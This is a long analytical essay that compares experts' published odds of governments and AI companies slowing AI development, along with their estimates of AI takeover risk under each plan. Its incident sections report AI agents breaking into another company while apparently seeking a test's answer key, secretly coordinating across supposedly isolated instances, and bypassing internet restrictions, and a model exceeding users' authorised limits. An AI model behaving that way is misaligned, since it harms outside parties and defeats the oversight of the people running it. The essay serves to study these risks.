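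Officials weren't working from a single plan either. The administration had tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. According to Platformer, one group of officials was phasing the company's models out of government while another was expanding access to Mythos. This is a bad sign for rules that leave much to officials' judgment. The AI Futures Project thinks limits based on assessed risk are the best approach if regulators carry them out well, but warns that a government could use them to punish a company it dislikes. A rule about shares of computing power would treat all companies alike.

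Kokotajlo has said he is more hopeful about governance than he was, but has not put a number on the change. His increased hope probably applies more to action at the national level than at any other, because the US government can, on its own, order an American company to withdraw a model.

Bills in Congress offer some further encouragement. Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, which would require developers to regularly send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would cover internal models with a demonstrated ability to greatly speed up AI research. A national slowdown would need to restrain these models, and without such reports officials might not know that one existed. But the bills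 may not pass, and neither reporting requirement would limit what a company may train.

The government also lacks staff. The Institute for Progress has recommended 184 people for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Fist and colleagues want at least $84 million a year for the center, and they think managing a coordinated response to automated AI research would take substantially more. Until Congress provides a budget near that minimum, a slowdown would have to rely on simple rules or outside auditors.

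On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. The accord does not require any signatory to slow down, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. It could help with a slowdown mainly if the government later gave the auditors the job of checking how companies use their chips, and enough access to do it.

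Kokotajlo gave his odds in August, before the accord and the president's vow. The accord is a reason to raise the chance of a national slowdown very slightly, but the vow is a stronger reason to lower it while the president is in office. He may not keep it, since another frightening incident could sway his administration as Mythos did.

How much the vow should matter depends on when the decisive systems arrive. Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research is the end of 2028, just before Trump's term ends. Suppose that if automation comes by then, a slowdown has to start beforehand or not at all, and that Trump would never order one. To keep the national tier at 16%, the next president would need a 32% chance of ordering one in the half of futures where automation comes later. If there were a 10% chance that Trump would order one, the next president would need only a 22% chance.

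## How likely is the leading developer to be cautious, and how likely reckless?

If no government slows AI development, the leading companies decide for themselves how much care to take. The five *AI 2040* authors who gave odds all think a careless leader is more likely than a cautious one. Hamamoto reports that each rates Plan D, a race at nearly full speed, as the most likely single path, at 25 to 50%. They give Plan C, in which the leading company spends part of its lead on safety, 10 to 20%.

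### Ten worried people in a careless company

In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research described what a careless company might look like. Its managers occasionally talk about the risks of advanced AI but don't take misalignment very seriously. Ten employees do, and they have some freedom to try things, as people at start-ups often do, but little political capital. The company will tolerate what they do only as long as leaving them alone is easier than firing them. Their measures have to be cheap, and colleagues will undo anything that gets in the way of their own work.

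Shlegeris calls this the "rushed unreasonable developer" regime and compares it with three others. In the "safety case" regime, a company aims for less than a 1% chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of use, and less than 5% even if a system tries hard to defeat the precautions. In the "rushed reasonable developer" regime, managers care about the danger but are too rushed to be careful. In the "existential war" regime, a developer considers losing to its own AI no worse than losing to its enemy, so it takes much larger risks.

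The two rushed regimes correspond roughly to Plans C and D. Shlegeris thinks the safety-case standard is probably too strict for companies under competitive pressure, and that it is "pretty likely" they won't hold themselves to it.

Shlegeris finds it "scarily plausible" that the world will end up relying on ten such people. He also considers it "pretty likely" that political will stays this low in at least some of the competing companies if powerful AI arrives soon. Because that claim covers only short timelines and some companies, someone who expects powerful AI in 2040 could accept it and still think the leading company will be careful. Shlegeris gave no numbers, so one reader might take "pretty likely" to mean 60% and another 85%.

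He is more confident when several companies are level than when one is clearly ahead. With a single leader, he thinks it "pretty plausible" that the leader is this irresponsible. If many companies deploy powerful AI at once, he thinks it "very likely" that at least some of them are. Simple arithmetic supports the difference. If each company has a probability *p* of being careless, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* companies is careless is:

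P(at least one careless) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a single leader has a 20% chance of being careless (*p* = 20%), the chance that at least one of five equal developers is careless is 67%, assuming they act independently. Real companies hire from one another and face the same pressures, so the true figure would be lower.

The tiers also work less well when companies are about level, because Plan C needs a leader far enough ahead to slow down. If five companies are level and four of them are careful, none of the four can slow down for long without falling behind the fifth. The outcome may look like Plan D even though most of the companies would have preferred Plan C.

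### How much computing power would the ten get?

Shlegeris imagined the team having 3% of the company's computing power, and readers argued about this figure in the comments. One said he had persuaded Shlegeris to raise it. He reasoned that ten people out of about 1,000 researchers might expect 1% of the chips. He thought they could get more because some of their requests, such as monitoring how employees use the company's models, would be obviously sensible for several reasons.

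A commenter who drew on experience at Google started from the same 1% but adjusted it down instead of up, to about 0.3%. The commenter reasoned that safety staff don't train the largest models, so they need fewer chips than the average researcher. The company would also value their work less, since otherwise other researchers would already be doing it. The commenter thought a well-chosen team might get 1%, but ten safety researchers picked at random would not. Someone defending the higher figure agreed that a few of the ten would need unusual political skill.

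Another commenter pointed out that 3% would be a lot of money. OpenAI once promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time, to be used over four years, and later withdrew the offer. The commenter thought 3% of a leading company's present computing power was probably more than OpenAI had promised. A company in a hurry would have to give that much to people working on a problem it didn't care about.

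By Lifland's 1% threshold in *AI 2040*, Shlegeris's company would be in Plan D at 3%, on the boundary between Plans D and E at 1%, and in Plan E at 0.3%. Greenblatt's 2025 scheme requires only a small team with limited computing power for Plan D, so the company would qualify at all three figures. The classification matters because Greenblatt put the takeover risk at about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E.

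A team getting 0.3% instead of 1% doesn't justify adding 30 percentage points of risk. The commenter who proposed 0.3% didn't think the difference was very important, since a team could still do useful safety work with that much. Their main objection was that almost every useful precaution makes someone's work harder, so the team would run out of goodwill before it ran out of chips. A threshold based on computing power leaves that out. It also counts the whole company's spending on safety, which could include work by people outside the ten.

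Lifland's Plan D has many more safety staff than Shlegeris's. Hamamoto reports 200 researcher-years of safety work during the race, which lasts about a year, so roughly 200 people would be working on safety. Even if five companies shared them equally, each would have 40.

The ten could also lose what influence they had, and one commenter suggested three ways. The company might restrict information so tightly that a safety team couldn't see what other teams were doing. Managers might decide that people worried about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them. Or, once AI systems did most of the work, a small trusted group might build superintelligence without telling the rest of the staff. Any of these could turn a Plan D company into a Plan E company without an announced change of policy.

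Some of the ten might leave. By one commenter's count, about six people had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. A former employee replied that distrust of the leadership was a significant reason for leaving, but that bad safety policies were not. If that is typical, a company could keep its safety staff by being more trustworthy, without changing its safety policies.

### What would make a leader cautious?

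Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* is written for an imaginary developer, Magma, whose only objective is to minimise the risk of a takeover by AI or by humans. Magma will even take dangerous steps if they serve that goal. No real company has a single objective, but a company can fall well short of Magma and still count as a cautious leader. It has to have a lead long enough to be useful and be willing to use it up for safety.

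Which company is in front matters because safety-minded staff aren't spread evenly. In the discussion of Shlegeris's post, one person who advises such staff usually told them not to leave companies with very few safety researchers, but made an exception for Anthropic, where many people would try to put reasonable precautions in place. *Have we already lost?* gave a similar concentration of talent at Anthropic as a reason for pessimism. The concentration would help if Anthropic were in the lead at the critical time, but otherwise much of the field's talent would be working for one of the leader's rivals.

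The lead that matters is over the nearest rival, whatever its nationality. Kokotajlo's six months is an estimate of the American lead over China, and the leading American company may have a much shorter lead over the next American company. A company may not know how long its lead is, because its rivals keep their best systems private. One commenter on Shlegeris's post found it hard to imagine an AI company giving way even to a rival it trusted. The commenter suggested that companies find ways to prove they are ahead without revealing how, and promise in advance to yield to any rival that proves it is ahead.

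Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote an alignment roadmap to accompany *AI 2040*, as advice for a Plan C company. They assume such a company has a lead of one to twelve months and managers who will slow down for several months but are still inclined to press on and accept a large risk of takeover to win. They advise the company to keep going until its systems could automate both AI research and safety research, and only then to pause. It would spend most of its lead during the pause and keep the rest for after it hands the work over to its AI systems.

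A company that followed this advice would look much like a racing company until the pause began. Outsiders would have little evidence of whether it would pause except its promises and how it handled smaller decisions. Even its managers may not know what they would do, since they would face the choice with more money at stake and a rival close behind.

Greenblatt and Larsen don't give a probability that a company will follow their roadmap, but they expect companies to behave much less reasonably. They think companies will probably build more capable systems too quickly and never formally decide to hand over control, because humans will become too slow to follow what is happening. They also discuss a leader that stops and lets rivals overtake it to put everything into safety work. They call this "self-immolation" and think it quite unlikely, because chief executives will push hard to stay ahead,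 but they think people might later see it as the obviously right choice.

The probability of Plan C can be broken into steps:

P(Plan C) = P(no government slowdown) × P(willing company leads) × P(lead long enough) × P(company spends it)

The probability of each step is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. For example, invented values of 65%, 60%, 60% and 65% multiply to about 15%, the middle of the *AI 2040* range. Someone could therefore think each step more likely than not and still consider a cautious leader unlikely.

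### What the *AI 2040* authors expect

The published odds can also be used to estimate how likely the authors think companies are to be cautious if the choice is left to them. All five authors put Plan C between 10 and 20%. Dividing that by the combined chance of Plans C and D gives a range for each author's estimate. The true figures would be slightly lower, because the calculation leaves out Plan E.

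| Author | Chance of Plan D | Chance the leader slows, given Plan C or D | Takeover risk given Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen | 50% | 17–29% | About 70% |
| Kokotajlo | 30% | 25–40% | About 70% |
| Dean | 30% | 25–40% | About 50% |
| Greenblatt | 28% | 26–42% | About 20% |
| Lifland | 25% | 29–44% | About 50% |

Larsen is the most pessimistic about whether companies will slow down, and he and Kokotajlo are the most pessimistic about what happens if they do. "We're currently on track for this really scary status quo," Larsen told Axios when *AI 2040* came out. Greenblatt expects companies to be nearly as careless as Kokotajlo and Dean expect, but he is much more hopeful about Plan C. Greenblatt and Larsen wrote in their roadmap that misaligned takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the roadmap, which fits Larsen's estimate of 70% better than Greenblatt's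 20%.

The roadmap's version of Plan C is also broader than the event these odds describe. Lifland's Plan C requires a company to choose to slow down for at least a month. Greenblatt and Larsen say their advice also applies if the US government regulates its companies as strictly as it can without losing to China or sabotaging it. Lifland calls that case Plan C+ and gives it separate odds of 8 to 25%. The chance that somebody could use the roadmap is therefore considerably higher than 10 to 20%.

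*AI 2040* calls Plan C better than Plan D but still a bad plan. In its scenario, the companies tell the president after the pause that they can put 20% of their computing power into safety research and stay comfortably ahead of China. That is 20 times the minimum for Plan D. *AI 2040* still considers this unlikely to be enough, because it expects safety teams to be too small, too rushed and too optimistic about their own work.

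### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic introduced a rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, built around safety roadmaps and risk reports. In earlier versions, it had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

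The new rule is close to the definition of Plan C, which asks a company to use its lead for safety, something a company level with its rivals can't do. Someone who cared only about the cautious-leader tier could conclude that Anthropic had dropped a promise it should never have made and had kept open the pause that matters, one made while ahead of its rivals.

But Anthropic decides for itself what counts as a significant lead. If the leading companies stay close together, it can always conclude that its lead is too small, and so can every other company with a similar rule. The rewrite also showed that a company can remove a safety promise whenever it likes. Planners who had relied on such promises to get several companies to pause together lost their clearest example.

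*Have we already lost?* describes becoming more pessimistic by April, partly for this reason, but in words rather than as a probability. It blames several companies, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from Anthropic's rewrite. *AI 2040* published its odds in July and could already take the rewrite into account.

### The Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, and it moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated independently and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an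 unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

In late July Kokotajlo described the incident to 80,000 Hours as real-world loss of control, in which a model hacked another company while looking for an answer key. A month later METR reported a slightly different motive, concluding that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

The attack is evidence of carelessness at one of the companies most likely to lead. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to trace it to its own agents, four days after the victim had gone public. A company that can't tell what 1,200 of its agents are doing in a test would struggle to supervise the much larger numbers that planners expect to do AI research. OpenAI then published a detailed account, and outside investigators examined the attack. Under Plan E, the company might have had nobody who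 wanted a published account or an outside investigation.

Kokotajlo became more hopeful about the race. He cut his odds of Plan D from 30% to 20%, a change that came up in the Lawfare interview and is the only numerical revision by a planner that anyone has linked to these events. A company's failure can show that companies are careless now, but it can also make a careless race less likely by frightening them or their governments into taking more care later. Kokotajlo evidently gave more weight to the second effect.

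His new figure doesn't show how much of the change concerns companies. If he left Plan C between 10 and 20%, the chance that the leader slows, given Plan C or D, rose to between 33 and 50%. It would have risen that much even if he had moved the ten points to government action and become no more hopeful about any company. He could not have been responding to OpenAI's training pause, which the company announced on 18 August, two weeks after the interview.

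### The August pauses

Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI said on 18 August it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare models for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

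Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external hacking tests and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

No law required these pauses. Both companies gave up research time while their rivals were free to continue, as a cautious leader must. The pauses also showed that someone in each company, unlike the ten people in Shlegeris's company, had the authority to stop expensive work.

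However, two weeks is about half the month that Lifland requires for Plan C, and a quarter of Greenblatt's two-month minimum. The pause also covered only one kind of training. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers six days after restarting its largest run, so the pause seems to have delayed the company very little.

How much a planner should learn from the pauses depends on how likely a careless company was to pause too. A planner might start by giving the leader a one-in-three chance of slowing down if companies alone decide. If a cautious company would pause after such an incident 90% of the time and a careless one 60%, the pause should raise that chance to 43%. But a careless company would also want to avoid lawsuits, new regulation and bad publicity. If it would pause 85% of the time, the chance rises only to about 35%.

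Kokotajlo compares aligning AI to building a safe car, which costs extra because it needs seat belts and airbags. Making AI safe may also take extra time, because a company may have to train a model for longer. On that view, a cautious leader has to accept delays even when nothing has visibly gone wrong, which is why planners want more than short repairs. The August pauses followed visible failures, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do without one.

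### Amodei's essay and the outside evaluators

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, September 2026).

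The proposal works better than Plan C when several companies are about equally advanced. Companies that slow down together don't need a lead, and evaluators inside them could check that each was keeping its word. The evaluators might also provide the trusted evidence about who is ahead that Shlegeris's commenter wanted, which would make it easier for companies to promise to yield to the leader.

Of Amodei's three steps, bringing in evaluators delays the companies least. An evaluator can report that a company is going too fast, but someone else has to slow it down. In February Anthropic had made its own pauses depend on its lead over competitors, and in September Amodei said that slowing the industry would require agreement among them. Both positions are reasonable for a company that fears being overtaken, but they mean Anthropic could sincerely support a slowdown for years without slowing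 down itself. The White House accord later that month also provided for outside auditors, and it too is voluntary.

No planner is known to have published new odds because of the essay. On 30 September Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee. According to Hamamoto, he recommended that the industry be much more transparent and that the leading companies cut the share of their computing power used to automate AI research from about half to something like 10%. He was still asking for changes well beyond the evaluators. His median date for automated AI research was still the end of 2028, which leaves little time for voluntary coordination to develop.

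### OpenAI pauses again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

By 25 September OpenAI had announced a broader pause covering training, testing and tool-using work with its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government sites during the summer.

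On 28 September Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits its users had authorised.

Together, these decisions are the strongest evidence from 2026 that a leading company might give up lead time for safety. The September pause had no fixed end date and was to end only when a safety condition was met. It also covered work inside the company, which matters because in planners' scenarios the greatest danger comes from models that a company uses for its own research before releasing them. If the pause lasted until late October, it would exceed Lifland's one-month minimum, although he has in mind a slowdown while AI systems are automating research.

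The decision to shelve the model is weaker evidence of caution than the pause. An agent that exceeds its authority is a bad product, and OpenAI's agents had already hacked another firm, so the company had obvious commercial reasons not to sell it. Managers who cared nothing about takeover might have made the same choice. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI delayed a model because its researchers didn't yet understand why it behaved well, even though it had passed its tests and customers wanted it.

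OpenAI also decides alone whether its safeguards are good enough to resume. It restarted its largest run in August after a pause of a few weeks, and agents were causing trouble again by late September. This could mean that OpenAI is learning to stop sooner, or that it resumes before it has solved the problem.

*AI 2040* had not changed its published odds in response when Hamamoto reread the scenario and its supplements on 4 October. They still gave 10 to 20% for Plan C and 25 to 50% for Plan D. They also still listed Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan D as 30%, two months after the Lawfare interviewer had given it as 20%.

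## Can these estimates be compared, and how far can they be trusted?

Scott Alexander puts the chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed AI pause at about 40%, more than twice Kokotajlo's 18% for Plan A. They worked together on *AI 2027*, and in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. Either they judge the politics very differently or they are forecasting different things.

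The table lists the figures planners have published. The source for Kokotajlo's revisions is the host of Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*. The table omits planners who described likelihood only in words. Barnett and Scher, for example, wrote in 2025 that the default path has "a high likelihood of catastrophe", which could mean 50% or 95%.

| Author and date | Event | Deadline | Condition | Figure | Revision and stated reason |
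|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040* authors, July 2026 | Plan A "or something like it" | None stated | None | 5–20% | None as a group |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Plan A | None stated | None | 18% | Up from 15%, after the Hugging Face attack |
| Alexander, probably 2026 | Well-designed US–China pause | Point of no return | None | About 40% | None |
| Alexander, probably 2026 | Talks lead to such a pause | None stated | US seeks a pause today | 15% | None |
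| *AI 2040* authors, July 2026 | Plan B | None stated | None | At least 8% | None |
| *AI 2040* authors, July 2026 | Plan C+ | None stated | None | 8–25% | None |
| *AI 2040* authors, July 2026 | Plan C | None stated | None | 10–20% | None |
| *AI 2040* authors, July 2026 | Plan D | None stated | None | 25–50% | Kokotajlo from 30% to 20%, after the Hugging Face attack |
| Greenblatt, October 2025 | Takeover | None stated | Plan A | 7% | 19% in 2026 for a different Plan A; no reason reported |
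| Greenblatt, October 2025 | Takeover | None stated | Plan D | About 45% | Same in 2026 |
| Greenblatt, October 2025 | Takeover | None stated | Plan E | 75% | None |
| *AI 2040* authors, July 2026 | Takeover | None stated | Plan A | 19–30% | None |
| *AI 2040* authors, July 2026 | Takeover | None stated | Plan C | About 20–70% | None |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Takeover | None stated | Plan D | 90% | None |
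| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Total catastrophe | None stated | Plan A | About 15% | None |
| Alexander, probably 2026 | AI wants to eliminate humanity | Point of no return | Companies' present safety effort | 20% | Considered 12%, kept 20% |

### Different clocks and different deals

Alexander is the only one who attached a deadline to the chance of a deal, the "point of no return" after which humans would have no plausible way to stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. In the scenario he considers most likely, it comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s. Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research is the end of 2028, so he expects governments to have much less time.

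If the chance of a deal were the same every year, a 40% chance between 2026 and 2040 would mean about 3.6% a year, or only about 9% by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo's 18% by then would mean nearly 8% a year, so on these assumptions he is the more hopeful of the two about any given year. The assumptions are crude, since he also allows for later dates and the chance would rise and fall with events, but the difference in deadlines could account for the whole gap between the two estimates.

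Alexander's "pause" is close to Plan A, despite its name. It would let companies keep training at a slow rate that both governments had agreed on, while each government monitored the other's datacenters. But his deal also has to satisfy most of the AI safety community, and a weak treaty that counted as "something like" Plan A might not. Alexander is less optimistic about a complete stop, because he expects technology to reach a point where small groups outside both governments' control could race ahead.

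Alexander puts the chance of success at 15% if the present administration suddenly decides to negotiate, and he thinks it would probably mishandle the talks. His 40% chance of a deal can be higher only if conditions improve, because a deal can't be more likely than its chance of success when somebody tries. He expects that they might improve through an AI disaster, a growing fear that AI is moving too fast, or a new US government that wants a pause.

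Alexander and Kokotajlo also disagree about what China would want. Alexander thinks China is losing the race and would welcome almost anything that buys time. Kokotajlo suspects Chinese leaders believe time is already on their side. A planner's estimate of how willing China is to make a deal therefore depends partly on whether the planner thinks Beijing expects to catch up without one.

### Different catastrophes

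Kokotajlo's 15% under Plan A is for "total catastrophe", while the *AI 2040* range of 19 to 30% is for takeover alone. Alexander's 20% is narrower still, covering only AI systems that want to eliminate the human population. If that doesn't happen, he sees a further 30% chance that humanity permanently loses most of its potential in some other way, such as a dictatorship or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. If the 30% applies to the remaining 80%, the combined risk is 44%.

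Alexander's 20% and Greenblatt's 45% for Plan D are estimates of different outcomes. An AI that seized control and left people alive would count as takeover for Greenblatt but wouldn't count toward Alexander's 20%. Alexander may be far less worried than Greenblatt, but the gap between the two figures isn't enough to show it. When Buck Shlegeris asked Greenblatt for his "P(doom)" on the Redwood Research podcast, Greenblatt began by saying that the answer depended on how you define it.

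Alexander also explains why he doesn't lower his 20% risk estimate to 12% to account for the 40% chance he gives a pause. One reason is that he already considers the futures with a pause safer, with slower progress and more warnings. He also thinks a pause mostly postpones the danger. He puts the risk without any pause at only a few points above 20%. Yet he estimates a 20-point difference in risk between having an excellent safety team with years to work and having a rushed, mediocre one. Those views are compatible only if a pause would often fail to provide the excellent team.

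### Outcomes without a letter

On Lawfare, after describing Plans B, C and D, Kokotajlo said the United States could also slow down on its own and hope that China followed, an option he said was "not even on this table". He now recommends something close to that. If it happened, a scorer might first classify it as Plan C+ and then, if China matched the American rules, as "something like" Plan A.

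A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement described another missing case, in which the US government takes over the AI companies. The reader pointed to the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, and to Prohibition as proof that American politics can produce drastic bans. The reader also argued that candidates would try to outdo one another if AI dominated an election, and that a takeover is simpler to explain than a treaty. *AI 2040* does merge the leading laboratories under the president in its Plan B, but as part of a fight with China. It has no separate lettered plan for a takeover followed by a deal.

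The reader thought this was the more likely route to a treaty, because a government frightened enough to negotiate with China would be unlikely to leave the technology in private hands. It would still be an international slowdown, but it would concentrate power in one office. Plan A is designed to prevent that, so the risk figures for Plan A would not apply to it.

### How much evidence does a revision need?

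If a planner's estimate of the chance of an international deal rises from 5% to 20%, the odds go from 1:19 to 1:4. To justify this, the new evidence must be 4.75 times as likely if a deal is coming as if it is not. Kokotajlo's revision after the Hugging Face attack implies a factor of only 1.24, so the hypothetical planner would need about seven independent pieces of evidence of that strength.

The size of a change in an estimate also limits how strongly the planner can have expected the news that caused it. A consistent forecaster's estimate today equals the average of the estimates they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely they think each is. If an event would raise a consistent planner's estimate from 5% to 20%, they can't have given that event more than a 25% chance, because a higher chance would have put their original estimate above 5%. The table applies both tests.

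| Revision | Odds before and after | Factor | Highest chance the news can have had beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative planner, deal, 5% to 20% | 1:19 to 1:4 | 4.75 | 25% |
| Kokotajlo, Plan A, 15% to 18% | 1:5.7 to 1:4.6 | 1.24 | 83% |
| Kokotajlo, Plan D, 30% to 20% | 1:2.3 to 1:4 | 0.58 | 88% |
| Greenblatt, takeover under Plan A, 7% to 19% | 1:13.3 to 1:4.3 | 3.1 | 37% |

The two figures in Greenblatt's row describe different plans, so the gap between them is not a change in his estimate. If he had revised a single estimate by that much, it would be the largest change in the literature and would need explaining.

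Kokotajlo's revisions easily pass this check, because he could have thought an attack like the one on Hugging Face quite likely and still changed his estimates as much as he did. A high probability makes sense for such an attack, since AI agents break out of tests for technical reasons that have little to do with diplomacy.

A much worse event would raise estimates more, though perhaps by less than people expect. Alexander gives a 50% chance that, before the point of no return, some AI disaster or near-disaster will scare the public as much as the September 2001 attacks did. His 40% estimate for a deal would fit, for example, a 65% chance after such a shock and a 15% chance without one. The shock would then multiply the odds of a deal by about 2.8, well short of 4.75. A planner who starts at 5% and also gives the shock a 50% chance can't consistently go above 10% when it arrives. A planner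 who thinks a deal is very unlikely, but that a disaster would make one likely, must also think a disaster is unlikely.

Decisions by the officials who would negotiate a deal should usually count for more as evidence than accidents do. But governments with no intention of slowing down also have reasons to talk. If a pair of governments heading for a deal would open something like the September dialogue 80% of the time, and other pairs 60% of the time (both figures are invented), the dialogue multiplies the odds of a deal by 1.33. That would raise Kokotajlo's estimate from 18% to about 23%. He has not published a new figure.

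Planners could also count the same news twice. OpenAI's pauses followed its agents' attacks, and Amodei's essay came out while the industry was still dealing with them. If a planner gave the attacks, the pauses and the essay a factor of 1.5 each, multiplying them would give about 3.4. But if the attacks made the pauses and the essay almost certain, whether or not a deal was coming, the combined factor would stay close to 1.5. It also has to include the president's vow never to "stifle" AI, which has a factor below one.

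### Are these separate opinions?

Greenblatt's odds for his own five plans are not an independent check on *AI 2040*, because he is one of its six named authors. Alexander also worked on it, according to thezvi. Shlegeris, who praised it as the best summary of the available plans, works with Greenblatt at Redwood. Richard Ngo, its best-known friendly critic, helped improve it before publication. Agreement among these people is weak confirmation of their estimates, because they have read the same drafts and argued over the same points.

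Statisticians have a simple way to express this. If the errors of *n* forecasters all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is worth as much as this many independent forecasts:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the five authors' odds have a correlation of 0.8, they are equivalent to about 1.2 independent opinions, or about 1.7 if the correlation is 0.5. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it would have to be very low for the five sets of odds to count as close to five independent opinions.

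The estimates are easier to trust because they differ enough to suggest that the authors didn't copy one another or feel pressure to agree. Estimates of takeover risk under Plan C run from about 20% to about 70%, and Larsen thinks Plan D is twice as likely as Lifland does. Alexander puts the chance of a deal at 40%, twice the top of the authors' range.

The estimates share the premise that superintelligence may come soon and could be very dangerous. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom thezvi quotes, finds the scenario so implausible that he struggles to know where to start. If he is right, governments may never see a reason for a strict deal, and the chance of Plan A is lower than any of the estimates, but the risk without a deal is also lower. People with his view have little reason to publish odds for each tier, so the table represents one side of a larger disagreement.

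### Does skill at forecasting AI carry over to politics?

The group's forecasting record is good, and much of it is public, so anyone can check it. thezvi describes Kokotajlo's earlier forecast *What 2026 Looks Like* as remarkably similar to the real 2026. Astral Codex Ten, which is written by a collaborator, has praised his "eerie accuracy" between 2021 and 2025.

Kokotajlo's past estimates of dates can also be checked. His median was 2027 when his team began writing *AI 2027*, 2028 when they published it, and 2030 in late 2025, before he returned it to about 2028. On Lawfare he directed listeners to a graph of these changes. There is no such graph for estimates of coordination, and there are only two estimates for Plan A.

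Most of this record concerns what AI systems can do. Kokotajlo says he was too pessimistic about politics a year or two ago, but one critic, Kyle Corbitt, found the technology in *AI 2040* plausible and its politics naive. He couldn't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese datacenters. The reader who expected a government takeover objected more broadly that politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects, and will connect them only if they first accept the safety community's picture of a race to superintelligence.

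thezvi replies that political ideas look hopelessly naive until the reasons become compelling, and then things change suddenly. A few months earlier, an accurate description of Washington's reaction to Mythos would have sounded fantastical. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who puts a deal at 1%. It is a weaker reason to raise 18%, because sudden changes can also wreck a deal.

Knowing about AI does help somewhat in predicting the politics. Governments react to what AI systems do, so a planner who sees a capability coming can also anticipate the alarm it will cause. It is also hard to name a group that would do better. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records on ordinary questions. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* quotes the institute's report that the two groups failed to converge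 on AI, despite months of debate and incentives to persuade each other. One explanation is that the experts lacked training in forecasting and the forecasters lacked knowledge of AI. Forecasting an AI treaty requires both, as well as some knowledge of Chinese politics.

The outcome will be only weak evidence of who is the better judge of politics, Kokotajlo or Alexander. Kokotajlo's estimate implies an 82% chance of no deal and Alexander's a 60% chance, so if no deal comes, that result will have been about 1.4 times as likely on Kokotajlo's estimate. If a deal does come, it will have been about 2.2 times as likely on Alexander's. A real test would need dozens of smaller forecasts, such as whether a given bill passes or whether Chinese and American officials agree to test a monitoring device.

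### What could forecasting platforms and surveys add?

Metaculus, which pools its users' forecasts, and prediction markets such as Polymarket and Manifold could provide opinions from outside this circle, but the planners don't cite any of their forecasts or prices as a reason for their figures. The disagreement in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament was about the danger from AI, so it doesn't give an estimate for any coordination tier.

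Alexander's own survey comes closest to the planners' questions. He invited readers of Astral Codex Ten to give their numbers for everything in his post, including the chance of a pause before the point of no return and the chance that talks would succeed if the United States opened them today. Because the wording is identical, their answers can be compared directly with his. But the respondents read his blog and chose to take part, and many probably learned about the subject from him, so a large sample would make their average precise but not independent of his views.

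The odds in a prediction market on one of these tiers would depend heavily on the question's wording. "Will the United States and China reach an agreement on AI by 2028?" might already have resolved as yes after the September summit, although neither country has to slow its AI training. To match Plan A, the question would have to be whether both governments had limits on new training runs in force by a certain date, with inspectors from each country working in the other's datacenters. A question on Plan B or C+ would need a minimum delay and someone designated to decide whether it had occurred. Plan C is harder still, because outsiders would need to know how a company was using its lead.

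Even a well-worded prediction market has to close on a date. A price for 2028 could be compared with Kokotajlo's estimate, but it would be little help in checking Alexander's 40%, most of which probably falls in the 2030s. A market open until 2040 would tie up traders' money for so long that few would bother to correct a bad price. Markets on AI takeover have a worse problem, since nobody expects to be paid after a takeover.

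### Could a low estimate lower the odds?

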